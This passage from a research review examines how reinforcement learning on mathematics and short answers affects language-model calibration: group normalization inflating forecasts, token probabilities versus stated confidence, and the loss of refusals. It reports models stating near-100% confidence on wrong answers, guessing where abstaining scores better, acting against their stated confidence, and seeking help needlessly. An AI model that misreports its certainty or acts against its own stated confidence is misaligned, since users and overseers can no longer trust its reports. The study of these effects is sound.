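Reasoning can also improve without an entropy collapse. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its original level, accuracy on AIME 2024 still improved and ended up higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. But preventing the collapse may not be enough to keep confidence down. Ma and colleagues used the same upper clipping setting, 0.28, that prevented the collapse in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and confidence still rose above 0.98. The two teams used different models and data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

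### Group normalization and exaggerated forecasts

Group normalization can cause overconfidence through a different mechanism. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This score is strictly proper, so it should favor honest forecasts.

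Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model predicts 0.70 in half of its attempts and 0.99 in the other half. All attempts in a group are scored against the event's single outcome.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for predicting 0.70 | Reward for predicting 0.99 | Advantage of 0.99 before dividing | Advantage of 0.99 after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.17 | +1 |
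| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −1.20 | −4.61 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Expected value | | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.39 | +0.40 |

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a prediction of 0.99 has an expected advantage of −0.39. It scores slightly higher than a prediction of 0.70 when the event happens, but far lower when it doesn't. Training would therefore make 0.99 less common, as it should.

The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.17 if the event happens and 1.70 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers turns the small gain into +1 and the large loss into −1, so the expected advantage depends only on how often 0.99 scores higher than 0.70, which is 70% of the time. The expected advantage of the 0.99 forecast is now 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.40, so training makes this exaggerated forecast more common.

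The same thing happens with any two forecasts in equal proportions, because the higher one always gets the larger reward when the event happens. Training therefore keeps favoring higher forecasts if the event is more likely than not, and lower ones if it is less likely than not. A Brier score reward doesn't help in this example, because the expected advantage of the 0.99 forecast is about −0.04 before the division but again +0.40 after it.

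Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on synthetic data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own true probability. Their minimal "language model" produced a single token, a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99. Trained with GRPO, it learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 50% and 0.01 for every category below 50%.

Their second experiment used real biological data. CRISPR can reduce the activity of a chosen gene, and a large published dataset records how thousands of these reductions affect human cells. Qwen3-4B had to give the probability, from 1% to 99%, that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. The researchers tested it on genes they had left out of training.

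The study compared GRPO with three alternatives. One was GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. The other two were RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group, and PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Neither RLOO nor PPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | Synthetic: AUROC | Synthetic: accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUROC | CRISPR: accuracy |
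|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Removing one operation from the formula reduced ECE in the CRISPR experiment from 0.292 to 0.036. Accuracy barely changed, because it depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the calibration problem. Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping limit and the number of updates per batch in the synthetic experiment, but neither affected calibration much.

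The CRISPR result may make GRPO look worse calibrated than it would be in practice. The researchers evaluated the three alternatives at the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same step, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. The ECE of 0.292 therefore reflects long training, and a developer who had stopped earlier might have kept a better calibrated model.

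Other work on forecasting supports this explanation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already warned that dividing by the standard deviation hides rare, large errors and can encourage overconfidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, to search for evidence and forecast real events. They found that the division made its probability forecasts worse but had little effect on how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct.

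Ye and colleagues also extend the theory to events with more than two outcomes. If outcome k has true probability q(k), and its rewards have standard deviation σ(k), a normalized update in a large group points towards a distorted probability:

distorted q(k) ∝ q(k) / σ(k)

They add a small constant to σ(k) to avoid dividing by 0. In the table's example, the distorted probability is about 96% instead of 70%. The distortion also depends on the model's current forecasts, which determine the standard deviations. Ye and colleagues show that with several outcomes, the distortion can make forecasts too flat or too sharp, or shift probability from one outcome to another. Normalization therefore often causes overconfidence, but not always.

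### Normalization with a right-or-wrong reward

These experiments rewarded predicted probabilities of uncertain events. The argument doesn't apply directly to most outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to fixed questions. The divisor question always has the answer 24, so its rewards never switch between outcomes with small and large standard deviations.

A binary reward avoids the distortion even when a model can't tell which of two answers is right. Suppose it diagnoses appendicitis in twelve of sixteen attempts and a kidney stone in the other four. If the patient has appendicitis, twelve attempts get a reward of 1 and four get 0, and if the patient has a kidney stone, those counts are reversed. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.433 in both cases, so dividing by it doesn't favor either diagnosis.

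*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows more generally that, under idealized conditions, GRPO with a binary reward maximizes a rescaled probability of a correct answer. The rescaled value always rises with the original probability, so normalization doesn't change which policy is best for any single question.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change how much weight each question gets. If a model's chance of success is p, the division multiplies the update by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 4.1 for one it gets right in fifteen attempts out of sixteen. GRPO therefore still gives relatively high weight to questions the model has nearly mastered, which might make probability concentrate faster. This is a much weaker claim than the one Bereket and Leskovec established. Jin and colleagues note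 that their calibration results agree with Bereket and Leskovec's, but the agreement doesn't show that normalization caused both.

### Commitment during reasoning

A model can also become nearly certain of an answer within a single response. In the opening case, the model drops a factor and writes "4 × 3 = 12, so 360 has 12 divisors". When it then writes its final answer, "12" is almost the only token that makes sense. Its probability may be 0.99 despite the earlier mistake, because this probability measures how well the answer fits the reasoning already written.

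Suppose the model's reasoning leads to the correct answer, 24, in 60% of attempts and to 12 in the other 40%. Once it has reached either number, the model writes that number with a probability of 0.99. Its confidence in the final answer, measured by token probability, is therefore 0.99 on every attempt, but its accuracy is only about 60%. The model's uncertainty still shows up in the disagreement between attempts.

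*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme version of this in models that process both images and text. A model reasoned about and answered each of 200 questions from MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, several times in one conversation. Its first answer had some measurable uncertainty. After one round, with the earlier reasoning and answer still in the conversation, the probability of its answer rose close to 1. This exaggerates what happens in a single response, because repeating an earlier answer is easy. But on another set of image questions, the final answer also tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning had mentioned it more often, even if it was wrong.

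*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that language models are more confident in their answers when they reason before answering, and that the increase is larger when the answer is wrong. It adds that a coherent argument can also persuade the reader, which makes a confident wrong answer harder to catch.

Committing to an answer early might also raise stated confidence. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) models a system that picks a hypothesis at the start and then writes text that supports it. The system states higher confidence as the supporting text grows, but its chance of being right stays the same. This result follows mostly from the paper's assumptions. Reasoning can also expose a mistake and lead a model to a different answer, but the assumptions rule this out.

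None of these experiments compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. Commitment can arise in any model that reads its own reasoning before it answers, so prompting alone can produce it, but training could still make it stronger. A model that reaches the correct answer of 24 in its reasoning but then writes 42 gets no reward, so training should teach it to copy its conclusion reliably. If it learns this as a general habit, it will copy wrong conclusions just as reliably.

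### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about which reading of confidence should rise, and about what should stop it.

| Cause | Reading that should rise | What should reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of probability | Token probabilities throughout the response, and agreement between samples if the answers also become less varied | Rewarding entropy, or raising the upper clipping limit |
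| Group normalization | Stated probabilities, when the reward scores them | Not dividing by the standard deviation |
| Commitment during reasoning | Token probabilities of the final answer | Measuring confidence before the reasoning starts, or by agreement between samples |

The effect of concentration on stated confidence is harder to predict. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% in most attempts and 60% in the rest. If concentration leaves only the more common figure, stated confidence rises, but it would fall if 60% were more common. Concentration should therefore make stated numbers less varied, but raise them only if high numbers were already more common. If training never involves stating a number, any such effect would be indirect, through changes to the shared weights.

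Only the normalization explanation has passed a direct test, in which researchers removed the suspected cause and calibration recovered. But that test applies to forecasts, not to the right-or-wrong training that Ma and colleagues used. Either concentration or commitment could explain the higher token probabilities in their experiment. They sampled eight answers to each problem, so comparing how often those answers agree before and after training would help separate the two explanations. If wrong answers agreed more often after training, the model's answers would have become more concentrated. If only the probability of the final tokens had risen, commitment would be the better explanation.

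## Token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour can move apart

Suppose a model answers the divisor question with 12 and gives that token a probability of 0.99, but writes 60% when a user asks how sure it is. It then enters 12 in a quiz where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%. If the model does the same on many questions and gets 60% of them right, its stated confidence is calibrated, but its token probabilities and behaviour are overconfident.

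Users mostly rely on what a model says and does, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Token probabilities matter more to developers and to software that filters answers automatically.

### Two readings of the same answers

Damani and colleagues took two of these readings from each of two models trained with a binary reward. They trained one on a version of HotpotQA in which two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They trained the other on mathematics problems.

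| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA model, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA model, six other question sets | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics model, three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The HotpotQA model got 37% of its answers wrong. If it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE and Brier score would both be 0.37 and its AUROC would be 0.5. The paper reports exactly these figures, so the model almost certainly stated close to 100% confidence after nearly every answer. Before training, its stated confidence ranked answers only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.54, so training removed little ranking ability.

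The token probabilities were almost as inflated, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The difference may have been tiny, such as 0.999 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones, which hardly affects ECE. A developer could still use it to check the answers with the lowest probabilities first, or measure how often answers below 0.99 are right and show users that figure instead. Stated confidence can't be used this way when the model gives the same number after every answer.

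Neither measure was very useful on mathematics. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated token probabilities to the model committing to an answer while it reasons. This might also explain why token probabilities rank answers less well on mathematics, where the final answer often repeats the last line of a calculation.

The mathematics model's final-layer activations still contained some information about whether its answers were correct. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict correctness from these activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.65. On HotpotQA the same kind of probe reached only 0.55, well below the token probabilities, and no single measure was best on both tasks.

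Token probabilities do not always rank answers better than stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two in six models that provided both. In the four that answered without reasoning, token probabilities ranked answers better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a ten-level scale. In the two reasoning models, stated confidence ranked answers better in four of the seven model-test combinations that could be compared. Kumaran's explanation is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so the probability of one answer token captures only a little of it.

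Token probabilities and stated confidence can show opposite changes in overconfidence during the same training run. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, their measure of overconfidence rose for token probabilities and fell for stated confidence.

### Where the stated number comes from

A binary reward does not depend on the confidence a model states, so that confidence must come from what the model learned earlier or from side effects of training on the answers.

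In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that inflate its stated confidence. Two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced the wrong answer with the correct one. They measured how strongly the model preferred high ratings (70 to 99) to low ones (0 to 30) in each version.

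They focused on cases where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered the preference for high ratings, meaning that the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. They traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Within each model, most of the same components were important on all three sets of questions, so the inflation seems to be general rather than specific to one subject.

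Zhao and colleagues then replaced the activations of ten components with fixed averages while the model rated its confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018. But its Brier score was 0.161, about what a model would get if it were right on 20% of the questions and always stated 20% confidence. The change may therefore have lowered the ratings without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

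This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It tested two finished instruction-tuned models without comparing them to a base model or an earlier checkpoint, so the components could have acquired their role at any stage of training.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, measured how much information a model's stated confidence can leave out. Gemma 3 4B-it, another small instruction-tuned model, answered 1,000 trivia questions. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first answer token and 0.837 for a linear probe on its internal activations at the best position.

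Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to state how often it had answered similar questions correctly across ten samples. The AUROC of its stated confidence on new questions rose to 0.774. This result came from an exploratory analysis after the pre-registered version of the experiment failed, and the model learned to write only 5% or 95%. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to state confidence that reflects more of the information it has about its errors, which binary rewards do not train it to do.

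### A few favourite numbers

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used three released models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, to sample ten responses to each question in a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. The stated confidence levels clustered on a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

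This clustering is hard to train away because a model learns only from numbers it actually writes. The paper derives how strongly a reward pushes the model towards each possible number:

push towards a number = its probability × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The model writes "95%" in 99 attempts out of 100 and "60%" in the other one. Writing "60%" has an expected reward of −0.24, compared with an average of about −0.36 across all attempts. Because the model writes "60%" only 1% of the time, the push towards it is 0.01 × 0.12, or about 0.001. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be about 0.03, or 25 times as strong.

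Wang, Luo and colleagues saw this effect when they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, which is correctness minus the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't improve, because the model mostly shifted between a few dominant confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Fan and colleagues also report that confidence sampled as text collapses to a handful of values. Wang, Luo and colleagues propose an extra round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to widen the range of values the model states.

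A binary reward doesn't provide even this weak push, so a model that mostly states a few high confidence values before training should keep stating them, apart from random drift and side effects. If its accuracy rises while its stated confidence stays the same, it would become less overconfident. This may be why stated confidence looked less overconfident after training in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

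A model's stated confidence also depends on things unrelated to whether its answer is right. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with the reward of Damani and colleagues and found that it often stated different confidence when it gave the same answer in different words. The prompt also affects stated confidence. Damani and colleagues asked their HotpotQA model, which was trained only on a binary reward, to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. With the same weights, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other tasks.

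Some released models do much better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, but these figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. The researchers then kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence. The change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold, and crossing such a threshold could decide whether a person checks an answer.

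Meyer and colleagues also found errors in the answer key. Automatic marking had counted several correct answers as wrong. Correcting these and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%. Such errors can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, because some of its confident, correct answers are marked wrong.

### Confidence in a meaning

Token probabilities apply to particular wordings, but users care about an answer's meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses to the divisor question mean 24, the model's semantic confidence in 24 is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence in its most common answers matches how often they are right, so that answers with 70% confidence are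 right 70% of the time.

Base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated in this sense when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining loss, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from it would lower the loss. Pretraining should make this change if it is easy to learn.

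It is easy only if the model can predict its likely answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers the add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated.

This condition fails when a problem needs a long calculation, because the model reaches its answer only by working through the steps. When base models reasoned in writing on mathematics problems, their semantic confidence was too low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. If outcome-based reinforcement learning makes the samples agree more often on such problems, it could bring confidence closer to accuracy at first, and cause overconfidence only on harder problems.

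Finished instruction-tuned models were usually overconfident. When they reasoned in writing, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set of mathematics problems. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out. Their closest comparison of training stages used DPO, a form of preference fine-tuning, so it can't show the effect of a binary reward.

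Yu and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained three models with a binary reward on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then measured semantic confidence on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions. They derived this confidence from semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over the meanings of sampled answers. Confidence is 1 if all samples agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. The table gives averages over the four sets.

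| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

These averages barely moved, although the paper's abstract claims that a binary reward degrades calibration. Llama's average combines two opposite changes. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 19% to 31% and ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257. On the other three sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. The largest rise, from 0.119 to 0.169, was on NQ-Open, a set of search-engine questions. This training therefore preserved semantic calibration fairly well, but did some damage outside the training task.

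A longer or more effective training run might do more harm. Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA rose only from 23.6% to 25.5%, so its training may have been too weak to change much else.

Yu and colleagues also explain why a binary reward can't prevent consistent errors. Suppose two of eight attempts at the divisor question are right. The other six get a reward of 0 whether they all end in 12 or in six different numbers. If the model settles on 12, the agreement among its answers makes the error look like knowledge. Meyer and colleagues found such errors in finished models. When they drew three new samples for each error, all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

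### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A well-calibrated confidence estimate is of limited use if it doesn't affect what the model does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain, and stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point and an abstention earned 0. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91% when the penalty is 10 points, or 99% when it is 100.

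The researchers compared each model's choices with those its stated confidence called for. The table gives results on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a very hard set of expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers scaled the scores by the size of the penalty. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that match stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score if stated confidence decided |
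|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for a right answer. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. A few lines of code comparing their stated confidence with the threshold for answering would have avoided most of the losses, but even then, every model would have scored slightly better by never answering.

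In the two DeepSeek rows, the model stated lower confidence in reasoning mode, and its ECE fell from 0.74 to 0.47. But it still answered nearly every question, so its choices about whether to answer matched its stated confidence less often than without reasoning mode.

Models aren't always this rigid. Those that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond somewhat when a prompt stated the penalty, but the models in both experiments guessed far too often.

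Kumaran's main experiment seems at first to contradict these results. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that a choice would follow. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well stated confidence predicted both this decision and the answer's correctness. Four reasoning models took four tests each. In 15 of the 16 combinations, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference of 0.16 in AUROC.

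Both findings can be true, because the order of a model's stated confidence levels can match its choices even when its threshold for answering is far too low. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in nine answers and 70% in a tenth, and withholds only the tenth. Its stated confidence predicts its choices perfectly, but if the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, the model should withhold all ten.

Stated confidence might also predict abstention better than it predicts correctness simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level. Confidence would then predict abstention almost by definition, while correctness also depends on things the model doesn't know. Kumaran tried to rule this out by statistically removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models answering without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention,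 with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly measures a model's readiness to stand by its answer. This argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence for an answer, which is doubtful in reasoning models.

The median gap was similar in both groups, at 0.13 without reasoning and 0.16 for the reasoning models. This gives no sign that training for reasoning weakens the relationship between stated confidence and correctness, but the two groups mostly contain different models, so the comparison can't show what training changed.

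In an earlier experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that token probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for the other. The two were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and abstention seems to draw on both.

Models' actions don't always match their stated beliefs outside question answering either. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studies a game with hidden information and finds that a model's move sometimes disagrees with what it says it believes at that moment. The paper also cites concurrent work in which models' actions often contradicted their separately stated confidence when they bet on prediction markets, called tools or responded to a user who challenged them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a similar gap even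 when the model has already written its belief down, so the gap isn't only due to beliefs that the model represents internally but hasn't stated.

The mismatch can also take the form of excess caution. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models asked for help even when doing so was certain to lower their score. A model can therefore answer too readily when the alternative is to abstain and still ask for help too readily when that option exists, so abstention alone doesn't measure how cautious it is.

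### The effect of training on each reading

These studies of behaviour tested models only after training, so they can't show whether outcome-based reinforcement learning weakened the link between stated confidence and action. Studies of its effects on token probabilities and stated confidence compared models before and after this training, but covered only a few models.

| Reading | What outcome-based training does to it | Strength of evidence | What a user would notice |
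|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Raises them, while some ability to rank answers can survive | Moderate: several training runs, including one by Ma and colleagues | Nothing directly, but software that filters answers by probability may let more errors through |
| Agreement between sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Changes its calibration little on average, with some harm outside the training task | Weak: one study of three models, by Yu and colleagues | Asking again may bring back the same wrong answer |
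| Stated confidence | Doesn't push it up or down directly, so earlier habits can persist | Strong for the lack of a direct push, mixed for the side effects | Numbers near 100% after right and wrong answers alike |
| Behaviour | Gives the model a reason to answer instead of abstaining | Strong for the incentive, but these studies didn't measure its effect | A definite answer where "I don't know" would be better, sometimes next to a stated confidence that calls for caution |

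## From mathematics and code training to factual questions

Developers can use outcome-based reinforcement learning only where a program can check the result, so they train mostly on mathematics, code and questions with short answers. Users then ask the model about medicine, history and other subjects. A model that learned to give a number for every mathematics problem might also give a name whenever someone asks who won an obscure prize, even if it doesn't know the answer.

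To test this, researchers need to train a model on one kind of task and test it on other kinds before and after training. A few groups have done this with mathematics, reading comprehension or instruction following, but none of them trained on code alone. Many more studies compare a released reasoning model with a released chat model, which can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Stated confidence on untrained tasks

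Damani and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two separate runs with a binary reward, one on HotpotQA and the other on mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
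| Mathematics | Five other question sets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 |

ECE fell on the trained tasks and rose on the others. On HotpotQA, it fell because accuracy rose by 23 points, even though the model's stated confidence also rose, by at least 7 points. Before training, its average confidence was at most 93%, the sum of its accuracy (0.40) and ECE (0.53). After training, its Brier score showed that it stated about 100% throughout.

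The six other question sets showed the same rise in confidence, with almost no change in accuracy to offset it. The next table gives the results for each set.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5% | 12.4% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.8% | 62.2% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 88.6% | 90.8% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
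| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.8% | 38.6% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 80.1% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The model was already badly overconfident before training. Its average confidence was close to 90% or above on most of these sets, although its accuracy ranged from 13.5% to 88.6%. It looked perfectly calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because the questions were easy enough for its accuracy to match its usual confidence. Training raised its average confidence to about 100% on every set. The largest increase in ECE, on MATH-500, came more from a fall in accuracy than from the rise in confidence.

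One SimpleQA question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The base model answered Lisa Levin with 95% confidence and the trained model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100%, so either number would have misled anyone relying on it about equally.

The lost doubt mattered more on questions with missing paragraphs, the kind the model had trained on. Training lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence on these questions from 0.59, a weak signal of errors, to 0.50, which is chance level. In one example, the model had to give the nationality of Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born French actor, without the paragraph that contained it. The base model noted that it couldn't be certain and answered "Italian" with 80% confidence. The trained model wrote that Sernas was American, without any caveat.

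### How much of the rise came from training

The way the researchers asked for confidence may explain part of the rise on other tasks. They told the base model to analyse its confidence and write a number along with its answer. They didn't give the trained model this instruction. Instead, they added the start of a sentence about its confidence after its answer, and the model completed the sentence with a number. When they did ask the trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39, slightly lower than the base model's 0.40. The trained model's prompt was still much more detailed than the base model's. But changing the prompt removed the whole increase, so the increase is weak evidence that training itself did much harm.

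Another problem with the mathematics run is that its accuracy and ECE on other tasks add up to slightly more than 1, which is possible only if the model was underconfident on some answers. For HotpotQA, the paper reports an accuracy of 49.7%, an ECE and a Brier score of 0.55, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always stated 100% confidence and got 45% of answers right would have the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC, so the 49.7% accuracy may come from a different evaluation. A discrepancy of a few percentage points matters here because the reported rise in ECE is only 0.04.

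Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models and found almost no change in calibration on other tasks. ECE on those tasks stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. In both cases, accuracy rose by about 3 points, which offset a similar rise in confidence. These results do not cleanly isolate the effect of a model's first exposure to a binary reward. OLMo 2's developers had already used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the model may have become overconfident before the HotpotQA training.

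Damani and colleagues' comparison changes two things at once, because the runs that also rewarded calibration required a confidence figure during training and the binary-reward runs didn't. The binary-reward models' figures near 100% could therefore reflect a lack of practice at stating confidence. Researchers could check by requiring a figure in every training response but still rewarding only the answer. If confidence also rose in that run, lack of practice couldn't be the reason. Damani and colleagues didn't train such a model.

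Group normalization can't be responsible, because Damani and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO in all of these runs.

### Refusals after mathematics training

Unlike a stated number, a refusal directly affects the reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether mathematics training makes models less willing to refuse. They trained four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In the standard training, every problem had an answer, so this reply always earned a reward of 0.

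The researchers then used three sets of unanswerable questions. Two contained mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, such as finding the number of divisors of an unspecified number. The third, SelfAware, contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets. On UMWP, one of the mathematics sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems before training and 8% after. One problem described consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard but left out the starting number. After standard training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

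The models were not trained on factual questions, but after training they rarely refused those either. On SelfAware, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama each refused 1% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 9%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused 16%. These low refusal rates are better evidence that the effects of training carried over to factual questions than the change in stated confidence is, because the reward gives a clear reason for them and the prompt stayed the same.

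Shi and colleagues report that refusal rates could fall by more than 80%, but average refusal rates over the three sets were already low at the start of training, between 0 and 20%. A fall from 20% to 2%, for example, is a 90% reduction, but for every 100 questions it adds only 18 answers that the model should have withheld.

The test also counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know." in the final-answer box. A model that explained what was missing from the problem but put something else in the box got no credit. Some of the measured fall could therefore be a change in how models phrase their doubts.

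Group normalization can't fully explain the loss of refusals, because Shi and colleagues trained with PPO, which doesn't use it. The incentive to guess is enough to explain the loss.

### Adding unanswerable problems

If a lack of reward for refusing causes the problem, rewarding some refusals should help. Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite training problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making a quantity vague. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for responding "I don't know" to them. Refusing an ordinary problem still earned 0.

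The next table compares models after standard training with models trained on the mixture. The last column is the average over five sets of ordinary mathematics problems.

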